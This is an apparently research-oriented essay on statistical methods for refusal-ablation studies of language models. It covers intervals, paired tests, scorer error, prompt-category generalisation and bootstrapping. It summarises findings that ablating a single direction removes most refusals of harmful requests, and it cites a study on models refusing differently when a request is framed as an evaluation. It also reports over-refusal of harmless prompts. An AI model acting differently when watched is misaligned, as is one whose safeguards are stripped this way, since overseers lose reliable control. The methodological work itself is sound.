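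Confidence intervals for a refusal rate are widest when the rate is 50%. At that rate, they extend about 12 percentage points on either side with 64 prompts, 10 with 100, and 5 with 400.

### Which interval to report

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 20,000 datasets of each size, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to their target, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

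The average coverage of 92.5% understates the problem for ablation studies because it weights all refusal rates equally. At a true refusal rate of 2%, coverage with 100 prompts is only about 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for evaluations with thousands of questions. But they argue that a researcher can't easily tell in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Miller's advice also assumed many questions, and one of his worked examples called for 969. The disagreement therefore matters most for smaller tests, like those common in refusal research.

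Later simulations also favour the Wilson interval, with some reservations. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, but it fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate measured on 15 to 100 items. A researcher who wants guaranteed coverage can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is slightly wider.

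### Before and after on the same prompts

Researchers normally test the same prompts with and without the ablation. In an invented example, ablating one attention head lowers the number of refusals from 80 in 100 to 70:

| | Refused after | Answered after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Answered before | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the researcher treats the two rates as separate samples, the interval for the drop runs from −1.9 to 21.9 points, so she cannot exclude zero. But the model tends to refuse the same prompts both times, which makes the difference more stable than two unrelated samples would suggest. Miller's formula for paired data takes this into account:

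variance of the difference = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

For one prompt, the variance of the difference is 0.16 + 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.17. The standard error over 100 prompts is therefore 4.1 points, and the 95% interval narrows to 1.9 to 18.1 points.

McNemar's test uses only the 18 prompts whose outcome changed. If the ablation had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then be 3.1%, so the fall is significant at the usual 5% level. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this exact test for paired comparisons and Wilson intervals for single rates.

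Arawjo prefers a less cautious version, mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and here lowers the result from 3.1% to 1.9%. For the size of the drop, he recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one prompt to each of the two groups that changed before applying the paired formula. Here the interval runs from 1.4 to 18.2 points. Bowyer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for paired results, but in Arawjo's simulations Bonett-Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster.

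### Detecting a change of 10 points

Before running a study, a researcher can estimate how many prompts she needs. For one yes-or-no result per prompt in each condition, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true change in the refusal rate and d is the share of prompts whose outcome changes in either direction. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. For a fall of 10 points:

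| Outcomes that change | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% stop being refused, none start | 71 |
| 14% stop, 4% start | 134 |
| 20% stop, 10% start | 228 |
| Different prompts in each condition, 80% against 70% | 291 per condition |

With only 100 prompts, the invented study has about a 68% chance of detecting a true effect of the size it found. If 18% of outcomes still changed but the net fall was only 5 points, it would need 558 prompts.

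The formula slightly underestimates the number of prompts needed for the exact McNemar test. With only five changed outcomes, the p-value is 6.25% even if all five go the same way, so a significant result requires at least six. This raises the number in the top row from 71 prompts to 78.

A power calculation is hard to interpret unless it states how many outcomes change. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives a chance of more than 99% of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% on 373 pairs. By the formula above, the chance is that high only if the two models differ on at most about 21% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, they would differ on half the pairs, and the chance would be about 79%.

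When replies vary from run to run, generating several per prompt also helps detect smaller differences. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one reply to ten per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Comparing the drop with a control

A significant drop in the refusal rate shows that the ablation had an effect, but removing almost any important component can disrupt a model. A garbled reply contains no refusal phrase, so general damage can look like a specific effect on refusal.

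Suppose the researcher also ablates a randomly chosen head from the same layer, and refusals fall from 80 to 76. Both ablations start from the same baseline, so the studied head's extra effect is the difference between 76 and 70, or 6 points. She calculates the interval for this difference by pairing the two ablated runs. If the model refuses 12 prompts only under the random ablation and 6 only under the studied one, the Bonett-Price interval runs from −2.6 to 14.4 points. The studied ablation differs significantly from no ablation, but she cannot conclude from these data that the studied head matters more than the random one.

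A single random control head may also be unusual. If the studied head were no different from 19 randomly chosen heads, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest drop. Reaching the 5% level by ranking therefore requires at least 19 random controls, regardless of the number of prompts.

Random directions are often too easy a comparison, because activations may have only a small component along them, so removing them changes little. A matched control is closer to the studied ablation in how researchers obtained the direction or how much removing it changes the activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports results that can serve as such a control. The researchers ablated different difference-in-means directions in Gemma-2 9B and tested each on the same 227 prompts, which the model refused without intervention. Directions from 11 separate prompt sets each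 stopped between 0% and 14% of the refusals. Directions from short questions drawn across those sets stopped 79% on average, so removing just any difference-in-means direction would not explain the larger effect.

In the same study, the choice of extraction prompts could matter far more than the choice of test prompts. For Qwen 7B, the researchers computed five directions, each from a new sample of 33 refused prompts mixed across the 11 sets. Ablating each one separately stopped between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals on 232 test prompts. The confidence interval for any one of these rates would extend only about 6 percentage points on either side.

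### When the rate has nowhere to go

Testing only prompts that the model refused in an earlier run sets the baseline at 100%. This suits a test of necessity, but any reply that changes by chance can then only lower the rate. If 7% of the replies switched from refusals to answers, the same share that changed between the two identical runs by Nguyen and colleagues, the refusal rate would drop by 7 points without any ablation. Repeating the unablated run would reveal this drop.

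A high baseline also hides interventions that strengthen refusal, since a model that refuses 98 of 100 prompts can refuse at most two more. Similarly, two ablations that leave no refusals look equally effective, even if one affects the model much more strongly.

A first-token score, such as the log-odds that Arditi and colleagues used to choose their directions, can still distinguish such ablations. After ablation, the average log-odds on the selection prompts was −4.2 for Qwen 72B and −14.4 for Gemma 2B, which correspond to refusal probabilities of about 1.4% and less than one in a million. Counting refusals among 32 prompts would probably miss this difference.

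Such scores also need fewer prompts, because they don't vary between sampled replies. In one of Miller's examples, where probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a third as many prompts give the same precision.

However, the first token may not show whether the reply is a refusal. For the Gemma and Llama models, Arditi and colleagues counted only the token "I" as a sign of refusal, but it can also open "I'd be happy to help". One reply from an ablated Qwen 72B began with a refusal and then complied. An ablation might also suppress the usual opening words while the model still declines in other words, so the researchers excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers. If a model reasons before it answers, the first token may be part of the reasoning rather than the reply.

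### When the scorer makes mistakes

Complete replies need a scorer, usually a list of refusal phrases or a classifier model, and both make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the scorer labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as not refusals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between them and the observed rate:

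observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true refusal rate of 8.2% produces an observed rate of 12%. The scorer misses a few real refusals, but it also mislabels 5% of the far more numerous answers. Testing more prompts narrows the interval around the wrong value:

| Prompts, 12% labelled as refusals | Wilson interval | Contains the true 8.2%? |
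|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% to 19.8% | Yes |
| 400 | 9.2% to 15.6% | No |
| 1,000 | 10.1% to 14.2% | No |
| 10,000 | 11.4% to 12.7% | No |

Rearranging the relation gives a correction known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the original 12 in 100, this gives 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. Applying it to the Wilson limits gives an interval from 2.4% to 17.4%, which is wider than before.

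Even this interval assumes that she knows the scorer's error rates exactly. If she estimated the specificity from 100 hand-labelled answers and the scorer got 95 right, the Wilson interval for the specificity is 88.8% to 97.8%. Across that range, the corrected refusal rate varies from about 1% to 11%. The formula can give a negative rate when the observed rate is below the scorer's false-positive rate, which can easily happen after a successful ablation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero.

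A scorer's overall agreement with people is not enough for this correction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares two scorers with human labels on 401 replies that three annotators labelled the same way. The classifier WildGuard matched those labels on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. If half the replies were refusals, 90% agreement could mean that the scorer missed a fifth of the refusals, or that it caught them all and mislabelled a fifth of the answers. The annotators disagreed on the other 11% of the original 450 replies, often because the model had asked for clarification or given partial help. The result on those replies depends on the definition of refusal.

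If the example scorer's error rates stay the same before and after an ablation, it shrinks every change by 15%, so a true drop of 10 points appears as 8.5. But an ablation can change how the model writes, and therefore the scorer's error rates. Suppose the model now often adds "As an AI" before answering, and the scorer's specificity falls to 85%. A true refusal rate of 2% would then appear as 16.5%, and correcting it with the old specificity would still give 13.5%.

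Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing one correction between two models can reverse the sign of their difference. This happened on a set of biology questions, where the judges were much better at recognising correct answers from one model than from the other. Researchers running an ablation should therefore hand-label random samples of replies from both conditions.

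She can also use those labels in prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends and which doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity. It adds the scorer's results on the remaining replies to the human labels to make the estimate more precise. Suppose the scorer labels 12% of 1,000 replies as refusals. In a random subset of 200, people label 9% as refusals and the scorer labels 13%. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the scorer's 4-point excess from 12%, giving an estimate of 8%. Arawjo calculates that when the squared correlation between scorer and human labels is 0.4, the method is about as precise as using one and a half times as many human labels alone. His software requires at least 15 human labels and 50 scored replies.

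## How many kinds of refusal must the prompts cover?

Confidence intervals for refusal rates assume that prompts are sampled independently, but researchers usually pick a few benchmarks with a few categories each, then take many prompts from every category. A claim about refusal in general therefore requires generalizing first from the tested prompts to other prompts of the same kinds, and then from those kinds to kinds that nobody tested. Adding more prompts of the same kinds helps only with the first step.

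### A fallacy from the psychology of language

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in research on words and sentences, and named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. One experimenter draws a few nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that they type the nouns faster. Another experimenter draws different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant and hold up with new participants, because the nouns and verbs in each sample really do differ. But neither result generalizes to all nouns and verbs. For that, the experimenters need to test more words, and adding participants won't help.

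Each experimenter treated the choice of words as a fixed effect, assuming that any other choice would give the same result. Treating the words as a random effect means regarding them as a sample and adding the variation between them to the uncertainty.

Brain-imaging researchers made the same mistake for years, according to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017). In 63 of 100 randomly chosen experiments, the researchers clearly needed to generalise beyond the pictures or words they had shown, yet Westfall and colleagues knew of no such experiment that had treated both the people and the stimuli as samples. When they reanalysed several datasets with stimuli as a sample, most of the original test statistics were 50–200% too large. In their simulations, the exaggeration was worst with many participants and few stimuli, which corresponds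 in refusal research to a test with many prompts from few kinds. In the extreme cases that Forster and Dickinson simulated in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, false positives occurred at least ten times as often as intended.

Yarkoni extends the argument in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). Psychologists routinely treat people as a sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when their conclusions cover all of these. Anyone who makes a claim about a whole class needs to treat the members they tested as a sample of it. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates separately how much results vary between people, between stimuli and so on. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies this remedy to a benchmark of mathematics problems for language models.

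Language models may be even more sensitive to such choices than people. Ball and colleagues gave GPT-4 500 random lists of 15 words and asked how often "mango" appeared in each. It answered 61.2% correctly, with a conventional margin of error of about 4 points. When they reworded the question slightly, it answered 88.6% correctly. They point out that the conventional margin is only a lower limit when there are other sources of variation.

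### Eleven sets of refused prompts

The broadest comparison of kinds among the refusal studies discussed here comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Its 11 prompt sets come from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Prompt sets |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Harmful requests in general |
| SorryBench | Hate speech; crimes; inappropriate topics; unqualified professional advice |
| CoCoNot | Safety concerns; unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio; requests that treat the model as a person; incomplete requests; indeterminate requests |
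| XSTest | Unsafe requests, compared with harmless ones that sound alarming |

For each set, the researchers computed a direction in Gemma-2 9B from 32 refused and 32 answered prompts. They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions as typical. The median over all 55 pairs is 0.57, and the range is −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error cannot explain such low cosines, because directions from repeated samples of a single kind of refusal agreed far more closely.

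The directions form two clusters, one for the seven sets about safety and policy and one for the four about capability and missing information. The average cosine is 0.71 within the first cluster, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between them. However, all four sets in the second cluster come from CoCoNot. CoCoNot's own safety set has an average cosine of 0.64 with those four, compared with 0.38 for the safety sets from other benchmarks. Some of the gap between clusters may therefore reflect how different benchmark authors write prompts.

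Topic is a less likely explanation. The researchers labelled the refused prompts by subject, and each of the 11 sets covered many subjects, including politics and law.

The researchers label the XSTest set "over-refusal", but their appendix defines the refused prompts in that set as XSTest's unsafe requests. The direction separating wrongly refused harmless prompts from answered ones had an average cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction for harmful requests. Refusal of harmless prompts may therefore be another kind of refusal, which the 11 sets do not cover.

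### Adding a direction

Despite these differences, adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse. At full strength, each one made Gemma refuse nearly every prompt, harmful or not.

The two clusters differ more when the push is weaker. At 30% of full strength, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 56–82% of harmless prompts, while the four non-safety directions made it refuse only 38–40%. At 60%, the non-safety directions made it refuse 47–71% of harmless prompts and 94–100% of harmful ones, a balance similar to that of the safety directions at 30%. Both clusters seem to offer about the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals, but the non-safety directions need a stronger push.

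Qwen 7B provides a counterexample. With the direction for incomplete requests, it refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones, while each of the other ten directions raised both rates to at least 90%. The researchers had chosen the test prompts so that both rates should be 50% without any push, so this direction apparently did nothing. (Their tables cast some doubt on that baseline, since they list unsteered rates of 44% and 26% for Llama-3 8B.)

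The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that all cited the model's own limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma mostly replied that it did not understand, and with the safety directions it mostly mentioned harm. Llama was less consistent. With the direction for unsupported requests, its most common reason accounted for only 40% of refusals. Each result comes from 25 prompts, so the 95% interval for that 40% runs from about 23% to 59%.

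To separate reasons from topics, the researchers rewrote 32 safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities but kept the subject matter. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of five other rewritings, two did not move replies towards the intended reason, and three moved only 4 to 7 replies, which could be chance.

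Other studies support the distinction between whether a model refuses and why. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. Adding the direction for either kind generally increased refusals, strongly in Llama models and weakly in Gemma models, but the stated reasons differed. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* covers only two categories of refusal and reports that their directions are about 75 degrees apart in Gemma-2 9B. Moderate steering along one direction changed the wording of a refusal without changing whether the model refused.

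### Removing a direction

The 11-set comparison tested sufficiency, and it also tested necessity by ablating a single safety direction and counting the refusals that remained. Each set had 47 prompts that Gemma refused without intervention.

| Prompt set | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% | 11% | 15% |
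| Indeterminate requests | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Unsupported requests | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| CoCoNot safety | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| XSTest | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| WildGuardMix | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| SorryBench, four sets | 0–6% | 2–11% | 0–11% |

The researchers summarise the residual refusal on the four non-safety sets as roughly 0.3 to 0.5. That range fits Gemma, but residual refusal on incomplete requests is well below it in Llama and Qwen. Llama's residual refusal on two safety sets was also as high as on some non-safety sets. The Llama and Qwen columns are harder to interpret because the prompts were chosen based on Gemma's refusals, so those models may have answered some of them even before the ablation.

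A second experiment tested directions from many sources on one common pool of prompts. According to the main text, a direction built from prompts in all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly, stopping 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. But the appendix tables list those figures under other methods. The Gemma and Llama figures are for the best of five samples of short questions taken from across the sets, and the Qwen figure is for a direction computed from WildGuardMix alone. Directions from an even mixture of all 11 sets stopped on average only 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen.

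The appendix also gives separate results for the two clusters. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of safety and policy refusals that stopped, and the second is the share of other refusals that stopped:

| Prompts used for the direction | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, chosen by the model's own refusals | 3% / 0% | 8% / 24% | 8% / 23% |
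| WildGuardMix, chosen by the benchmark's refusal labels | 96% / 25% | 65% / 53% | 92% / 76% |
| Even mixture of all 11 sets, average of five samples | 57% / 16% | 30% / 52% | 37% / 31% |
| Short questions from across the sets, average of five samples | 96% / 35% | 73% / 52% | 57% / 40% |

Covering more kinds of refusal did not reliably produce a more general direction. The first two rows use the same benchmark and number of prompts, yet in Gemma one direction had almost no effect and the other stopped nearly every safety refusal. The selection of prompts within one benchmark mattered more than the number of kinds covered. But selection doesn't explain everything, because even the best direction in Gemma stopped only 41% of the non-safety refusals.

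### The case for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues' narrower claim, about refusals of harmful instructions, holds up well in Gemma. On the seven safety and policy sets, the model kept between 0% and 15% of its refusals after ablation of one direction.

Low cosines do not rule out a shared mechanism either. Since a difference in means picks up everything that sets the refused prompts apart, the direction for unsupported requests also contains whatever is peculiar to requests about audio and pictures. Eleven directions could differ in such incidental ways and still share one refusal component. Their cosines average 0.55, so a direction through the middle of all 11 would have an average cosine with them of:

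√((1 + 10 × 0.55) / 11) = 0.77

A shared component would explain why almost any direction produces refusals. That component might come partly from the harmless prompts, which the researchers took from the same pool for 10 of the 11 sets.

Some of the remaining refusals may not need a second mechanism to explain them. If a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to include it, a model whose refusal direction has been ablated can still ask for the text. The study's scorer tends to count requests for clarification as refusals, so it cannot distinguish a surviving refusal mechanism from a sensible response to an impossible request. A researcher could test this by supplying the missing article and checking whether the ablated model now answers.

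These arguments support the claim that one direction can account for most refusals of direct harmful requests in some models, which is narrower than the original paper's title. The evidence does not support the claim that all refusals depend on one direction, because every direction tested in Gemma stopped fewer than half of the non-safety refusals in the common pool. It also counts against a completely separate mechanism for each kind of refusal, because removing the safety direction in the first ablation experiment stopped 55–66% of Gemma's refusals in each non-safety set.

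### Does the direction carry over between languages?

Languages raise the same problem, since a researcher can test only some of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages. In each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for extraction, 32 for selection and 572 harmful ones for testing. Ablating the English direction sharply reduced refusals in every language where the model normally refused harmful requests. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai in three models left refusal rates of around 10% or less in nearly all of these languages.

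"Safety-aligned" restricts the claim to languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful prompts. Yoruba was the clearest exception, as Llama-3.1 8B refused only 17% of harmful Yoruba prompts even without ablation. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little training data.

The 8,008 test prompts per model are the same 572 requests in 14 languages. They give a precise estimate for each language, but the sample for a claim about languages in general is 14.

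Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table converts her results to refusal rates on harmful prompts:

| Source of ablated direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 95% | 75% | 12% | 8% |
| English | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Belarusian | 7% | 5% | 11% | 4% |
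| Bashkir | 94% | 56% | 28% | 15% |
| Tajik | 67% | 28% | 11% | 8% |

The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian one worked in most. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, and removing it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir itself. Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary", which fits the table. Her conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not work reliably in any language seems too strong, since removing the Tajik direction cut refusals in Belarusian from 75% to 28%.

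The failures may be partly because she took the Bashkir direction from layer 30, while the Bashkir and English directions were most similar around layers 35–40. The model also refuses so rarely in Bashkir that there may be little refusal for a direction to capture.

Ivanova gives a 95% bootstrap interval for every source and target, and none extends more than about 5 points from the estimate. These intervals reflect variation between prompts within a language, so they do not predict the result for a fourth low-resource language. She acknowledges that three such languages is a small sample.

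### Effective sample size

Prompts in the same group tend to give similar results. A group might be prompts that share a sentence template, since a circuit found on one template can fail on another, or prompts that draw the same kind of refusal. Suppose each group has m prompts, and the results of two prompts in the same group have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if sharing a group makes no difference, and 1 if every prompt in a group gives the same result.

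Each prompt then contributes its own variance to the group's average, plus a covariance of r times that variance with each of the other m − 1 prompts. This multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective sample size = number of prompts / design effect

With 5 templates of 20 prompts each and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 prompts have an effective sample size of about 15. If the model refuses 12 of the 100 prompts after an ablation, using the effective sample size widens the Wilson interval for the refusal rate from 7–20% to roughly 3–36%.

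| Groups | Prompts per group | Total prompts | Effective sample size when r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Using five times as many prompts from the same 5 templates barely increases the effective sample size, which can never exceed the number of groups divided by r, or 16.7 here. Spreading the original 100 prompts over 20 templates triples the effective sample size without extra computation.

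A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for refusal. In the first ablation experiment on Gemma, the share of refusals that remained ranged from 0% to 45% across the 11 sets. After allowing for sampling error, differences between sets account for about 23% of the total variance, so r is about 0.23. With 47 prompts per set, the design effect is 11.6, and the 517 prompts give about as much precision as 45 independent ones. The average share remaining is 19%, with a standard error of 1.7 points if the prompts are independent, but nearly 6 if the 11 sets are a random sample of kinds of refusal.

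The value of r depends on the intervention and the outcome, so a researcher has to estimate it from her own data. With only five groups, the estimate will be poor. A bootstrap that resamples whole groups doesn't need a value of r, but it also works badly with so few groups.

### Eleven kinds out of how many?

For a claim about nearly all kinds of refusal, each kind counts as one draw, however many prompts it contains. Suppose a researcher draws 11 kinds at random and finds the effect in every one. The bound for an unbroken run of successes is then:

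q = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) = 0.24

In Gemma, full-strength steering worked for all 11 directions, but the effect could still fail on up to 24% of kinds of refusal. In Qwen, where one of the 11 directions failed, it could fail on up to 36%. As with prompts, lowering this upper bound to 5% would take 59 kinds without a failure.

The 24% bound is too low if the kinds of refusal resemble one another. The directions for hate speech and crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, so success on one makes success on the other more likely. If each of the two clusters in Gemma counted as a single draw, the bound would rise to 78%.

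The main objection to all such calculations is that nobody drew the categories at random. Benchmark designers choose them on practical grounds, such as a company's usage policy or the prompts they can collect, and there is no complete list of kinds to draw from. It is also unclear what counts as one kind. SorryBench divides its 440 prompts into 44 fine categories, which the 11-set study combined into four. For the same prompts, an unbroken run would give a bound of 7% if they covered 44 random kinds and 53% if they covered four.

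This objection undermines the 24% as a measurement, but it gives no reason to treat the tested kinds as if they were the only ones. Without a random sample, a researcher who wants to generalise has to argue that the untested kinds resemble the tested ones.

She can avoid the problem by limiting her claim to a finite list of kinds and testing every one. Westfall and colleagues made a similar exception for experiments whose stimuli covered the whole population of interest. Von Recum and colleagues' 16 categories of refusal could serve as the list. If she tested 11 of the 16, chosen at random, and found the effect in all of them, she still couldn't rule out at the 95% level that it fails in two of the remaining five. Testing those five as well would leave only the uncertainty about prompts within each kind.

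## How is a bootstrapped confidence interval built for these results?

The bootstrap estimates how much a study's result would vary across fresh samples of prompts, using only the sample the researcher has. She draws new samples from it, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time. The method also works for results with no simple error formula, such as ratios, medians and whole circuits.

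### The procedure

For the average effect of an ablation, the steps are:

1. Measure the refusal score of each of the n prompts with and without the ablation, and subtract to get each prompt's effect.
2. Draw n prompts at random from these n, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the effects of the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually 10,000.
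5. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% percentile interval.

An invented study with five refused prompts shows the arithmetic:

| Prompt | Score before | Score after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| E | 6 | −1 | 7 |

The average effect is 4. A first resample of B, B, D, E, A averages 3.8, a second of C, E, E, D, B averages 5.2, and a third of A, A, C, B, A averages 2.0. The 95% interval over all 3,125 possible sequences of draws runs from 2.2 to 5.8.

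With only five prompts, the bootstrapped interval is too narrow. The standard t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five values, runs from 1.2 to 6.8. More resamples would not help, because they would all draw from the same five effects. With 50 prompts, the two intervals' widths are usually within about 4% of each other.

### Which units to redraw

The bootstrap should resample the units that the researcher sampled independently, which are normally prompts. A 100-token reply provides 100 logit measurements, but they all depend on one prompt, as do repeated replies to that prompt.

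Burnat and Davidson (2026) collected 840 replies from each model, but to only 20 requests, in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They worded each request in two ways, presented each wording as a safety evaluation, a live conversation and a neutral request, and sampled seven replies to each version. If a model always refused half of the requests and never refused the other half, treating all 840 replies as independent would give an interval of 50% plus or minus about 3 percentage points. Treating only the 20 requests as independent would widen that to plus or minus about 22 points.

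The choice of unit also affected one of Burnat and Davidson's tests. With the request as the unit, the effect of evaluation framing on refusal had a p-value of 0.007. They then repeated the test on only the seven requests whose two wordings matched most closely, treating 98 sets of replies as independent. The p-value fell to 0.001, even though the sample had shrunk by two thirds. It fell partly because the effect was larger in those seven requests, but they acknowledge that the second test overstates the evidence.

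When the researcher resamples prompts, each prompt's scores before and after the ablation should stay together, as in any paired comparison. In the five-prompt example, drawing the two scores separately would make the interval about 30% wider.

When prompts are related, a researcher should redraw whole groups of them. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three models 900 questions about 176 images. The questions could not be answered from the images. Because many questions shared an image, the researchers redrew images and kept every question about each one. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised the refusal rate of one model, InternVL3-2B, by 27.0 points, with an interval from 23.8 to 30.2. That interval extends 3.2 points on either side. It would extend at least 2.9 points if the questions were independent, so sharing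 images made little difference here. Groups matter more when their members give similar results, as prompts of the same kind often do in refusal studies.

### Redrawing the direction or circuit as well

Redrawing only the final judgments takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run again. But the direction or circuit is then held fixed, so the interval reflects uncertainty about how well that direction would work on other test prompts, but not about how well another direction found the same way would work.

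To answer the second question, the researcher also redraws the extraction prompts, computes a new direction and ablates it while the model answers the test prompts. She can compute each direction from the stored activations, but she needs new replies from the ablated model, or 6,400 replies for 100 directions and 64 test prompts. She should redraw the extraction and test prompts separately, so that no prompt moves from one set to the other. If she chose the layer by its results, she should choose the layer again for each resample.

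| What she redraws | What she must rerun | Uncertainty this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgments, by prompt | Nothing | Choice of test prompts |
| Extraction prompts | Direction and ablated replies | Estimation of the direction |
| Prompts used to score edges | Circuit discovery and circuit tests | Estimation of the circuit |
| Prompts used for selection | Choice of layer or circuit size, and the final test | Luck in the selection |

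Each new direction requires rerunning every later step that depends on it, so researchers often resample only the judgments. This omits the uncertainty from the choice of extraction prompts, which can be the larger part. In the Qwen 7B experiment described earlier, the choice of extraction prompts mattered far more than the choice of test prompts.

No row of the table covers systematic scoring errors, which recur in every resample.

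### A circuit tested on 64 prompts

For refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided 748 questions into five sets with no overlap: 256 for extracting the direction (128 harmful and 128 harmless), 64 for choosing where to intervene, 64 for scoring edges, 64 for selecting circuits and 300 for behavioural tests. They tested the circuits on 64 of the 300 behavioural test questions.

One experiment tested how much refusal a limited set of edges could preserve in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers removed the refusal direction throughout the model, then restored the normal values of only 10,699 selected edges. They selected the edges in two ways, directly from input to output or in two stages, before and after layer 15.

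| Condition | Refusals out of 64 | Refusal rate | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 63 | 98.44% | 95.31% to 100% |
| Refusal direction removed | 20 | 31.25% | 20.31% to 42.19% |
| Edges selected in two stages | 58 | 90.63% | 82.81% to 96.88% |
| Edges selected directly | 33 | 51.56% | 39.06% to 64.06% |

The limits in the last row are exactly 25/64 and 41/64 because a resample of 64 yes-or-no results can only give a whole number of refusals. For a single rate, the bootstrap simulates a binomial distribution, so it offers no advantage over a formula.

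The bootstrap is more useful for comparisons. The two selections differ by 39.06 points, with an interval from 26.56 to 51.56. The researchers also report how much of the gap between the first two conditions each selection preserves. This is (58 − 20) / (63 − 20), or 88%, for the two-stage selection and 30% for the direct selection. Both the numerator and the denominator vary with the sample, so the researchers recompute the whole ratio in each of 10,000 resamples.

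Ablating a selected circuit of 3,000 edges lowered the average log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, whereas ablating each of three random sets of the same size left it between 4.55 and 4.70. Resampling prompts does not measure how much random sets differ from one another, and three is a small number of sets for estimating that. Still, a gap of about 14 is very unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of random edges.

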